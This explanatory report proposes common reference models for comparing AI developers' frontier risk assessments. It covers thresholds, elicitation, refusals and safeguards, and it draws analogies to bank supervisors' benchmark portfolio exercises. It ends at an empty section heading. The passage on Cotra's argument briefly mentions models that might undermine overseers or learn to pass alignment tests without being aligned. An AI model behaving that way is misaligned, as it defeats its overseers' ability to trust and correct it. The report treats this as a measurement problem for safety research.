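# Common reference models for calibrating AI developers' risk assessments

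## Why two developers' risk verdicts cannot be compared directly

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before releasing a new model, they judge whether it could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They set out their rules for this judgment in a public policy called a frontier safety framework, and usually report their findings on a particular model in a document called a system card. Each company writes its own rules, picks its own tests and interprets the results itself.

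Suppose developer A concludes that its new model poses a low risk, and developer B concludes that its new model poses a high one. A's model may be safer. But A may also have tested less thoroughly, set a more lenient threshold, or taken its safeguards into account before choosing the label while B did not. An outsider who sees only the two verdicts cannot tell what explains the difference.

One proposed remedy is for every developer to run its own procedure on the same AI system, such as an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Any differences between the verdicts, beyond chance variation between repeated tests, must then come from the procedures. The shared system is called a common reference model, and together with a fixed description of its tools, safeguards, users and deployment, it forms a reference case. Banks have done something similar by applying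 their internal risk models to identical hypothetical portfolios.

### From a model to a verdict

A risk assessment procedure is everything a developer does to judge how dangerous a model is. It has about seven steps, and the large developers differ at all of them.

First, developers track different risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one for the automation of research. None concerns cyberattacks, although Anthropic notes that the policy does not cover every risk the company works on. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation,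 and a group of risks from automated AI research and misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers did not intend). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity and loss of control. A model with exceptional hacking skills could therefore cross a cyber threshold at the other three companies but not at Anthropic.

The next step is capability tests, which measure what the model can do. This section uses biology as the example for the remaining steps, because all four companies cover it and OpenAI publishes a good deal of detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests relevant to the lower of the company's two biological thresholds. In all four, the model must troubleshoot laboratory work, and OpenAI compares each score with an "indicative threshold" based on the performance of human experts.

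| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Even these four thresholds do not share one standard. Three approximate the 80th percentile of individual experts, while the 80% threshold for tacit knowledge is the score someone would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. Other developers also cannot simply adopt OpenAI's tests, because some use private data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer, exploratory OpenAI test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics have not yet made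 public.

A test score also depends on elicitation, the effort a developer makes to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. In October 2024, Anthropic recorded in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or make several attempts. It considered the risk of substantially underestimating the models' abilities low. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than the company puts into its assessments, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

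Refusals further complicate the comparison. A model that has learned to decline dangerous questions will score badly on a test made of such questions, regardless of what it knows. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which gives a deliberately high estimate of the model's ability. In the table, Astra exceeds two of the four thresholds on raw scores and three on adjusted scores, so a developer that reported raw scores would have weaker evidence of danger from the same model. For tests at its higher threshold, OpenAI uses another method and also runs a "helpful-only" version of the model. Using that version makes less difference than one might expect. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, both well short of the indicative threshold of 0.60.

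Interpreting a test score requires a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm with the AI system, how they would do it, and what stops them now. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for novices is laboratory skill, especially unwritten practical knowledge, so its tests concentrate on troubleshooting. A developer who believed that the main obstacle was obtaining materials would find the same troubleshooting scores much less alarming. For experts, OpenAI sees other obstacles, including the design of new pathogens, for which it tests predictions about proteins and viruses. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a team with resources such as millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs.

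A company uses its threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and companies' safety practices, quotes OpenAI's biological thresholds in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They are paraphrased below, beside the current thresholds of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

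| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model makes possible | Stated point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background | Making and deploying weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Doing without a scarce world-leading specialist, for weapons that could match or exceed the harm of COVID-19 | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
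| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the full production cycle without human intervention | None |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |

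The first, third and fifth rows describe roughly the same worry, and a very capable model might cross all three thresholds. A less capable model could easily cross one but not another. OpenAI asks about help in creating a known threat, while Google DeepMind asks about expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do. Terms such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" are not defined numerically. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic also writes that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

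The cyber thresholds differ more. Google DeepMind's is about helping people carry out high-impact attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two alternative conditions for Critical, and both describe a model working largely by itself. The model either finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal.

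Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a model can do, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and security. Companies disagree about whether the headline risk label should reflect them. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) states that the company could not rule out that the model, when tested without mitigations, reached its "high risk" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. With mitigations, Meta put the remaining risk at "moderate or lower" and released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, from the same summer, treats the company's models as High in the same two domains, and OpenAI also released them with safeguards it considered sufficient. Meta's "moderate or lower" describes a model with its safeguards, while OpenAI's "High" describes capability alone. Comparing the labels directly would therefore make Meta's model seem much safer, even though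 the two companies' findings before safeguards look rather similar.

A risk verdict can depend heavily on which safeguards the tested model has. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested several variants of one model that differed only in their safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early variant without the external biological filters rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, as the variants with full production safeguards had done throughout. Google DeepMind also considers what other companies have already released. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker protections, Google DeepMind may judge that its own release adds little risk. The same model with the same safeguards could therefore receive a different verdict a few months later.

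People make the final verdict. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. It called the biological rating a precaution that laboratory studies with human participants might still overturn. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling out that possibility required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

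### Model and procedure change together

Each developer applies its own procedure to its own model, so a comparison between developers changes both at once. The data therefore cannot separate the procedure's effect from the model's, a problem statisticians call confounding.

A little notation makes this clearer. Suppose that verdicts could be placed on a common numerical scale, and write V(A, a) for the verdict that developer A's procedure gives on A's model a. The gap between two published verdicts then splits into two parts:

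V(A, a) − V(B, b) = [V(A, a) − V(B, a)] + [V(B, a) − V(B, b)]

V(A, a) is the verdict that developer A's procedure gives on A's model a, and V(B, b) is the verdict that developer B's procedure gives on B's model b. The difference between these verdicts is the effect of the procedures, V(A, a) − V(B, a), plus the effect of the models, V(B, a) − V(B, b). The developers publish only V(A, a) and V(B, b). Without V(B, a), the verdict B would have reached on A's model, any split between the two effects fits the published results. If both developers assess a reference model r, outsiders can compute V(A, r) − V(B, r), in which only the procedures differ. This difference can stand in for the effect of the procedures on a to the extent that the procedures' verdicts differ on r in the same way as on a.

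Comparisons within one company are more reliable. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI's November system card rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. Because the same company rated both models in the same card, the different ratings probably reflect a difference between the models. Comparisons over time are less reliable. OpenAI cautions that safety scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and one of them revised the threshold for novel weapons.

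Shared tests only partly help in comparing developers' risk verdicts. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives results on the same four biology tests for Meta's own models as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores were close, and on one test, VCT, they ran from 46.9 for Gemini to 51.9 for Muse Spark Contemplating. Meta placed its model at "moderate or lower" risk with mitigations in place, but the scores don't show what OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have concluded about it, because they cover only one step of the assessment procedure. The same limit applies to exchanges of tests, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

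### Scoring the published frameworks

An easier approach would be to compare the frameworks themselves, since they are public. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

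These findings are useful for understanding what companies promise. The promises have some legal weight, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. But the scores cannot be used to settle the disagreement between A and B. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and they acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice. A company could score highly for defining its thresholds carefully and still run weak tests against them, and a company with a vague framework could employ very cautious people.

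There is also less to compare in risk analysis and evaluation, the part that matters most, where a company decides how much risk is acceptable and how to tell when a model exceeds it. Best practice across all twelve companies scored only 39% here, the lowest of the four parts, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make company decisions difficult to predict. If readers cannot predict from a framework how the company would judge a given model, the direct way to find out is to ask the company for its verdict.

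### Verdicts that rest on opaque judgment

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of AI systems escaping human direction, known as loss of control, are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its overseers. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She also thinks that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

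Her remedy is for companies and outside investigators to publish enough of their findings that other scientists can form their own view without trusting anyone's judgment calls. She argues that competitors would benefit too, because they learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, which rarely give enough detail for another company to replicate the work. She acknowledges limits, noting that METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

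Cotra's argument is about loss of control and applies less fully to biology, where OpenAI at least publishes scores beside numerical thresholds. But rating a model High because it exceeded three of four thresholds is still a judgment. Her argument also bears on what common reference models could achieve. If two developers rated the same open-weight model "low" and "high", that would show that their procedures differ, which no one can establish from their current reports. The developers would also have to disclose their intermediate results to show whether the difference came from elicitation, the threat model or the threshold.

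## How banks run their models on identical hypothetical portfolios

Large banks measure the risk of their holdings with their own statistical models, so bank supervisors have long had the same problem as readers of AI developers' risk reports. Supervisors address it with hypothetical portfolio exercises, in which many banks apply their models to the same invented holdings.

### Why banks use their own models

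A bank must hold capital, meaning shareholders' money and similar funds that can absorb losses, and it needs more if its holdings are riskier. In 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors that sets international standards, proposed a standard method for measuring the risk of losses from changing market prices. Banks objected that the method gave them little reason to improve their own risk management, took too little account of diversification, and would force them to measure the same risks twice. The Committee revised its proposal and explained why in *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995). The new rules allowed banks to use either a standard method or their own internal models, provided the models met certain standards, and the Committee wanted them in force by the end of 1997 (Basel Committee, 1996).

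These models mainly estimate value at risk, the largest loss a portfolio is likely to suffer over a set period at a chosen confidence level. When banks calculate capital requirements, they use a period of ten trading days and a confidence level of 99%, so the model implies a 1% chance of a larger loss.

In the most common method, historical simulation, a bank calculates how much its current holdings would have gained or lost on each day of, say, the past year. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 1% is two or three days. If the second and third largest losses are €110,000 and €90,000, their average, €100,000, is a reasonable figure for one-day value at risk. Many banks multiply this by the square root of ten to get a ten-day figure, here about €316,000. Supervisors then multiply the recent average of such figures by at least 3, because markets can behave worse than they did in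 the past. If value at risk stayed at this level, the capital requirement would be about €950,000.

Banks can use one year of market data or several, give recent days more weight, or simulate random market movements instead of replaying real ones. If one bank's data include a market crash and another's do not, the two will report different risks for the same holdings.

In the second half of 1994, 15 banks measured the value at risk of the same portfolio of about 350 positions, and their raw results differed widely. Some of the dispersion arose because it was unclear how to enter the portfolio, and some because certain banks had more sophisticated methods for handling options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a set price). After the Basel Committee accounted for both, slightly over half of the results were reasonably close, but significant dispersion remained, partly because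 some banks used only a few months of price history while others used several years. The Committee therefore proposed a minimum of one year.

Regulators have since added other measures, including stressed value at risk, which uses data from a one-year period of severe market stress, and the incremental risk charge, which covers losses on debt when borrowers default or their credit ratings change. The incremental risk charge has a one-year horizon and a 99.9% confidence level.

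### From written instructions to risk figures

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an agency of the European Union, runs a hypothetical portfolio exercise every year, and EU law requires banks with approved internal models to take part. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks from 13 countries. The Basel Committee's exercises in 2012 and 2013 followed much the same steps, but banks joined voluntarily.

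Supervisors first define the holdings. For 2025 the EBA described 105 financial instruments, covering shares, interest rates, currencies, commodities and credit. It combined them into 168 portfolios: 105 with a single instrument, 56 with several, and 7 large aggregates. Most of the instruments were simple. The EBA had simplified its portfolios in 2019, which improved the data and reduced dispersion.

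The portfolio descriptions have to be very precise. One of the simplest portfolios in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) consisted of 30 futures contracts on the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. The instructions specified that the bank was the buyer, and they gave the contracts' expiry date, the size of each contract, and the day whose closing index level determined the price. Under general instructions for all the portfolios, banks were to assume that they had entered every position on 10 May 2013 and had not changed it afterwards. They were to ignore funding costs and, as far as possible, the risk that the other party to a contract would fail to pay. Banks had to report any other assumptions they needed to make.

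Banks then book the positions, meaning they enter them in their systems. In the 2025 European exercise they did this on 30 January and left the positions untouched for the rest of the exercise. A large majority took their prices directly from the systems their traders use. The EBA considers this best practice because it keeps the exercise close to the bank's real trading.

Before calculating any risks, the banks report what each instrument is worth. Banks should largely agree on the present value of a simple instrument, even if they disagree about how much it might lose, so a bank whose price is far from the others' has probably booked something different. In 2025 the banks priced the instruments as of 5.30 p.m. on 6 February. If a price fell outside the middle half of the results, as about half of all prices do by definition, the national supervisor had to look into it and could ask the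 bank to price the instrument again.

Unclear instructions can make banks' prices diverge. For currencies, the average dispersion of prices across banks rose from 3% in 2022 to 8% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. It fell back to 3% in 2025, after the EBA clarified how to book currency forwards, which are agreements to exchange currencies later at a fixed rate. Without the price check, an outsider might have mistaken a misreading of the instructions for a real disagreement about value. But the EBA notes that this kind of error does not distort the risk measures, and the dispersion of value at risk for currencies rose slightly, from 9% to 11%.

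Other disagreements about price have persisted. Some banks still leave accrued interest out of bond prices, despite repeated reminders. Two commodity instruments had price dispersion of 27% and 26%, although their descriptions had not changed since the previous year. The EBA suspects banks follow different market practices for these products, in which case asking a bank to reread the instructions may not help.

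The banks submit their risk measures only after the price check. In 2025 they submitted them for 2 to 13 June, daily or weekly depending on the measure and their systems. The EBA used each bank's average over the period so one unusual day would not decide the result.

Supervisors then look for outliers. To remove misreadings and typing errors, the EBA drops any result more than two standard deviations from the median, calculating the standard deviation without the highest and lowest 5% of values. In 2013 the Basel Committee instead asked banks about every doubtful result and removed those they could neither confirm nor correct. A bank that had correctly applied an unusual model could therefore stay in the Basel statistics but be dropped from the EBA's. The EBA calculates its published dispersion after these removals, so it understates the spread of the raw results.

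Finally, supervisors try to find out why the remaining results differ. In 2013 the banks completed questionnaires about their methods, and international teams of supervisors visited six of them. In Europe, the EBA sends a list of outliers to national supervisors, who take up the issues with each bank.

### The Basel Committee's results in 2013

The Basel Committee published two such exercises in 2013. Its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013) reported the first in January, which involved 15 banks and 26 mostly simple portfolios. In the second, which took place in June, 17 banks from nine countries received 35 ordinary portfolios, seven of which were different combinations of the others. Ten of the banks also assessed seven correlation trading portfolios, whose value depends on how likely many borrowers are to default together.

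For the two broadest ordinary portfolios, the Committee estimated how much capital each bank would have had to hold.

| | Simpler positions only | All positions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest requirement | €8.6 million | €6.3 million |
| Highest requirement | €18.5 million | €19.7 million |
| Mean | €13.2 million | €14.3 million |
| Standard deviation relative to the mean | 24% | 26% |
| The same, with every multiplier set to 3 | 26% | 30% |

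One bank would have needed about three times as much capital as another for identical holdings. The figures for all positions come from a small sample, because the Committee could include value-at-risk results from only nine banks.

Some of the dispersion could have come from national supervisors, who can set multipliers higher than 3. In 2013 these ranged up to 4.5. The last row of the table shows the dispersion with every multiplier set to 3. In the first exercise, this adjustment lowered the standard deviation from 31% to 23% of the mean. In the second, it made almost no difference, and relative dispersion rose slightly. The Committee concluded that the vast majority of the variation came from the banks' own modelling choices.

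Banks' results differed more for some individual positions than for the broad portfolios, where the differences partly cancelled out. Banks also differed in how much they estimated that diversification reduces risk. For the portfolio containing all positions, diversification lowered value at risk and stressed value at risk by 60% to 87%, depending on the bank, and the incremental risk charge by 31% to 79%.

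Estimates could also differ widely for simple instruments such as share index futures. The highest value at risk for the FTSE futures was three times the lowest. To find out why, the Committee collected the daily profits and losses that nine banks had simulated for each portfolio over one year. It then calculated value at risk from each series in the same way, giving each day equal weight, averaging the second and third largest losses, and multiplying by the square root of ten. This removed differences in the length of the price history, the weighting of days, the choice of percentile and the conversion to ten days.

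| Portfolio | Standard deviation relative to the mean, as reported | After the common calculation |
|---|---|---|
| FTSE 100 futures | 27% | 3% |
| Inflation swap | 23% | 7% |
| Ten-year interest rate swap | 14% | 16% |
| Gold forwards | 23% | 19% |
| Government bonds with default insurance | 39% | 38% |
| All simpler positions | 32% | 14% |
| All positions | 42% | 30% |

Harmonizing these few choices removed about a third of the dispersion on average, but the effect varied widely by instrument. The choices explained nearly all of the dispersion for the FTSE futures, so the banks barely disagreed about the instrument itself. For the government bonds, the banks had simulated different gains and losses to begin with, so the choices explained almost none of the dispersion. This suggests that the banks disagreed about how those instruments respond to the market.

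The Committee could see where part of the disagreement between banks came from because it had their intermediate results as well as their final risk figures. This is probably the most useful part of the exercise for anyone designing a similar one for AI developers.

For the correlation portfolios, a single assumption could change the risk charge severalfold. One portfolio contained a contract that was due to end in December 2014, about 18 months after the exercise. Three banks let the contract's remaining life shorten over the one-year horizon of their models, while the other seven in effect kept it constant. The first three reported risk charges between 12% and 23% of the median, and the others between 45% and 1,291%. The effects of most individual choices were harder to isolate. The Committee tested whether banks that made a particular choice tended to rank higher or lower, but with at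 most 17 banks it also had to rely on expert judgment.

The Committee did not try to judge which banks' modelling choices were correct or how much variation would be acceptable. It considered some diversity desirable, because the financial system could be less stable if all banks modelled risk in the same way. But too much diversity would undermine confidence in banks' reported capital.

Agreement between models is also poor evidence that they are right, since they may all rely on the same misleading period of history. Supervisors check accuracy separately through back-testing, in which a bank compares its value at risk with its actual daily profits and losses. If losses exceed the estimate too often, the multiplier rises. In the 2025 European exercise, 31 of the 43 banks had a multiplier above 3, because of back-testing or a surcharge from their supervisor. The highest was 5.63.

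### Rules that narrowed the choices

Based on its exercises, the Basel Committee recommended better disclosure, a narrower range of modelling choices, and more consistent approval of models by national supervisors. By the time it published the second set of results, it had proposed detailed changes as part of a reform known as the fundamental review of the trading book.

The proposals matched the causes of dispersion quite closely. The Committee wanted to set several parameters that banks had been choosing themselves, including the observation period and the weighting of past days, and to limit how much credit banks could take for diversification. It also proposed that the incremental risk charge cover only defaults and not changes in credit ratings, because modelling those changes had contributed most to the dispersion. Banks would no longer be allowed to use internal models for correlation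 trading portfolios.

Another change replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond a chosen percentile. Value at risk marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins but doesn't measure how bad those outcomes get.

The Basel Committee then used hypothetical portfolios to test the proposed rules before adopting them. Its *Analysis of the trading book hypothetical portfolio exercise* (2014) reported mixed results. Expected shortfall and the new default measure varied across banks about as much as the measures they were meant to replace. Few banks correctly calculated the new charge for risks with too little market data to model, or the default charge on shares, and the Committee promised clearer definitions.

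A standardized charge can also vary if banks supply the inputs. For the correlation portfolios in 2013, the rules included a standardized charge and based a minimum requirement on it. This charge varied more across banks than any other measure, because every participating bank calculated it using its own estimates of the probability and cost of default. The Committee warned that minimum requirements of this kind may not reduce variation.

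### The European results for 2025

The EBA measures dispersion with the 25th and 75th percentiles of the banks' results, written Q25 and Q75:

dispersion = |(Q75 − Q25) / (Q75 + Q25)|

A quarter of the banks' results lie below Q25 and a quarter above Q75, so a few extreme results have little influence on the figure. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, which is necessary because some portfolios have negative prices.

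For example, the statistics on the incremental risk charge for the portfolio that combines all asset classes except correlation trading include results from sixteen banks. The lower and upper quartiles were 680,588 and 1,132,366. Their difference (451,778) divided by their sum (1,812,954) is 0.249, or 25%.

Dispersion is easier to interpret as a ratio. If dispersion is d, Q75 is (1 + d) / (1 − d) times Q25. At 25%, the bank at the upper quartile reports about 1.7 times as much risk as the bank at the lower one. The table applies the same conversion to the average dispersion of the three main measures.

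| Measure | Average dispersion, 2025 | Upper quartile as a multiple of the lower |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed value at risk | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge | 43% | 2.5 |

The formula can mislead when the amounts are tiny. For one portfolio of shares and options, the quartiles of value at risk were 1 and 29, which gives a dispersion of 93% even though they were only 28 units of currency apart. Value at risk for the other share portfolios was typically in the thousands or more.

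The EBA (2026) described dispersion across the main measures as stable and relatively low. This description fits value at risk, where dispersion fell from 27% in 2021 to 14% in both 2024 and 2025. It fits stressed value at risk less well, where dispersion rose from 21% to 27% in a year. Dispersion in the incremental risk charge has stayed between 42% and 49% since 2020.

Market conditions can change the dispersion of banks' results from year to year, even if the models stay the same. The EBA attributes the high dispersion of 2021 to volatile markets during the COVID-19 pandemic, which raised the risk figures and seem to have exaggerated existing differences between banks.

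The basic modelling method explains only a small part of the dispersion. About two thirds of the banks use historical simulation. Their average dispersion in value at risk was 15% for share portfolios, compared with 18% for all banks, and 11% for interest rate portfolios, compared with 12%. Banks that share a method still differ in how they weight past days, how they scale results to ten days, and whether they measure price changes in absolute or relative terms.

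The choice of stress period has a larger effect. Each bank picks a period that was severe for its own real holdings, usually one that includes 2008–2009 or 2011. The EBA recalculated the dispersion of stressed value at risk for the 22 banks that had chosen 2008–2009.

| Portfolios | All banks | Banks using 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 32% | 18% |
| Interest rates | 21% | 14% |
| Currencies | 26% | 11% |
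| Commodities | 21% | 12% |
| Credit | 36% | 29% |
| All combined | 22% | 10% |

This is weaker evidence than the Basel Committee's common calculation, which changed the method while keeping the same banks. The 22 banks may resemble each other in other ways, since they chose the period to suit their holdings. Dispersion did not fall when the EBA applied the same restriction to a rough estimate of total capital, though the EBA advises caution about that result because the restricted sample is smaller.

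Some of the dispersion arises because banks' models cover different risks. Supervisors may approve a model for general movements in share prices but not for risks specific to one company. When the EBA counted only banks with approval for both, the dispersion of value at risk for share portfolios fell from 18% to 10%. Several banks reported very low values for the incremental risk charge, which the EBA takes as a sign that their models leave out important risks. It adds that a high value does not prove that a model includes every risk.

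### How supervisors followed up

National supervisors returned assessments of 39 banks. They found no deviation from the benchmarks at 25 banks and considered the deviations at another 12 justified. The remaining two banks had unjustified deviations. One underestimated its capital requirement and the other overestimated it, and the supervisors gave both cases a low priority. The supervisors planned or reported action for three banks, only one of which had a deadline for improving its model.

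Supervisors most often attributed possible underestimates to a difference in methodology, which they cited in 10 of 36 responses. They also cited stand-in data, differences in calibration, and hypothetical portfolios that did not resemble the bank's real business.

These numbers could mean that most of the dispersion is harmless, or that supervisors accept explanations easily. The published results do not show which is true. "Justified" means that a national supervisor knows why a bank differs from its peers and accepts the reason, and in many cases the same supervisor had approved the bank's model. Supervisors use the exercise mainly to decide which banks to question, and a deviation does not automatically change a bank's capital requirement.

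### Potential and actual variation

Both the Basel Committee and the EBA stress that these exercises measure potential variation, not the variation in banks' actual capital requirements. The hypothetical portfolios contain far fewer positions than real ones and have a different structure. A bank may also handle an unfamiliar instrument badly with little effect on its own business. The EBA cannot use these portfolios to test some supervisory measures, such as limits on diversification or fixed additions to capital, because their effect depends on the bank's entire real portfolio. Testing them would require a much more realistic portfolio with thousands of instruments.

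The Basel Committee's hypothetical correlation trading portfolios understated how much the minimum charge mattered for banks' real portfolios. The minimum exceeded the modelled charge in only 4 of 68 cases, yet four of the ten banks reported that it was binding for the portfolios they actually held.

The EBA is not collecting results from internal market-risk models in 2026, to spare banks and supervisors the work. The reform that the Basel Committee proposed in 2013 is approaching in the EU, and the EBA expects most banks with internal models to move to the reform's new standardized approach, so it has given priority to checking that approach. Although the standardized approach prescribes a formula, banks' results for its main component still differed in the 2025 exercise, with an average dispersion of 8%. This was lower than the dispersion of any internal-model measure. The EBA plans to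 include the new generation of internal models in 2027.

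## Comparing judgments of rare and severe risks on the same case

A bank's daily profits and losses soon reveal a serious error in its market-risk model. Defaults on loans to large companies provide much less evidence because they are rare. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers and estimates that each has a 0.1% chance of defaulting within a year. It should expect one default a year. If the true chance is 0.2%, there would be two on average, but about 40% of years would still have one or none. The bank would need many years of records to notice that its estimate was half the true figure, and even more because defaults cluster in recessions.

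AI developers have a harder problem because there is no track record for the catastrophes they assess. Defaults by safe borrowers and accidents at chemical plants are therefore closer comparisons than market risk. In both fields, several assessors have judged the same cases.

### Borrowers who rarely default

To assess a loan, a bank estimates two main quantities. The probability of default is the chance that the borrower will fail to repay in full within a year. The loss given default is the share of the money that the bank would lose if that happened. Banks with approved internal models enter both into a formula set by regulators to get the loan's risk weight. A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its assets, each multiplied by its risk weight. Its capital ratio is its capital as a percentage of that sum.

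The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports an exercise in which 32 major international banks estimated the credit risk of the same governments, banks and companies, few of which ever default. In the wider study of more than 100 banks, most of the variation in average risk weights arose because the banks held different assets. Having every bank assess the same borrowers largely removes that source of variation.

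The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed about how risky those borrowers were, both in the probability of default and in the loss given default. The Committee estimated that these disagreements could move some outlying banks' capital ratios by as much as 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. For a bank with €10 of capital and €100 of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12% would mean counting the same assets as €83, and a ratio of 8% as €125. The most cautious bank's figure could therefore be about one and a half times the least cautious bank's. Most banks fell within a narrower range.

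Estimates were closest for companies and furthest apart for governments. The Committee thought scarce default data might be one reason for the disagreement, especially about how much banks would lose if a government or another bank defaulted.

### The same loans at several banks

Banks often fund a large loan together, which is called a syndicated loan. Each bank makes its own estimates for its share, so researchers can compare how banks with real money at stake judge the same borrower, without inventing a portfolio.

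*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compares estimates that the US Federal Reserve collected from nine large American banks in May 2011. The estimates cover 659 loans, mostly to large public companies, and at least two of the banks assessed each loan. The median probability of default was 0.36%. When two banks assessed the same loan, their probabilities differed by more than 0.17 percentage points about half the time, and by more than one percentage point in over 10% of cases. The median loss given default was about 41%, and half of the pairs of estimates differed by more than 13 percentage points.

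These gaps could mean that some banks are always more cautious than others, or that the banks simply disagree loan by loan. Firestone and Rezende separated the two with a regression:

Y(i, j) = βX(i, j) + γ(i) + δ(j) + ε(i, j)

Here Y(i, j) is bank j's estimate for loan i, and X(i, j) describes the bank's relationship with the borrower, such as whether it led the syndicate. The term γ(i) covers everything about the loan that is the same for all banks, δ(j) is the bank's general tendency to estimate high or low, and ε(i, j) is the remainder. The same calculation for AI would estimate a developer offset, the amount by which one developer rates all reference cases higher or lower than its peers do.

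For the probability of default, only three of the nine banks differed from the middle bank by a statistically significant amount. For the loss given default, seven did. The lowest bank's estimates were on average 12.8 percentage points below the middle bank's, and the highest bank's were 17.4 points above. To see what this means for capital, consider the regulatory formula, leaving out an adjustment for the loan's remaining term:

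K = LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

K is the capital required per euro lent, PD the probability of default and LGD the loss given default. N is the cumulative normal distribution, and R reflects how strongly borrowers' finances move together. The term beginning with N is the probability of default in a year so bad that, under the formula's assumptions, it occurs once in a thousand years. Capital is proportional to the loss given default. If the middle bank's estimate of that loss is 40.7%, the lowest bank's would be about 28% and the highest bank's 58%, so the highest bank would need about twice as much capital as the lowest for the same loans.

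Firestone and Rezende suggest several reasons why banks disagree more systematically about losses than about defaults. Banks can learn about losses only from the few loans that default, while every loan adds to their data on whether borrowers default. Rating agencies published default rates that banks could use as a benchmark, but little comparable data on losses. The rules define default more clearly than loss, and some banks may be better at recovering money. Banks also tended to hold smaller shares of loans to which they assigned high losses, which suggests they believed their own estimates. But a bank that only wanted to save capital would also prefer loans with low estimated losses.

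### Banks with less capital

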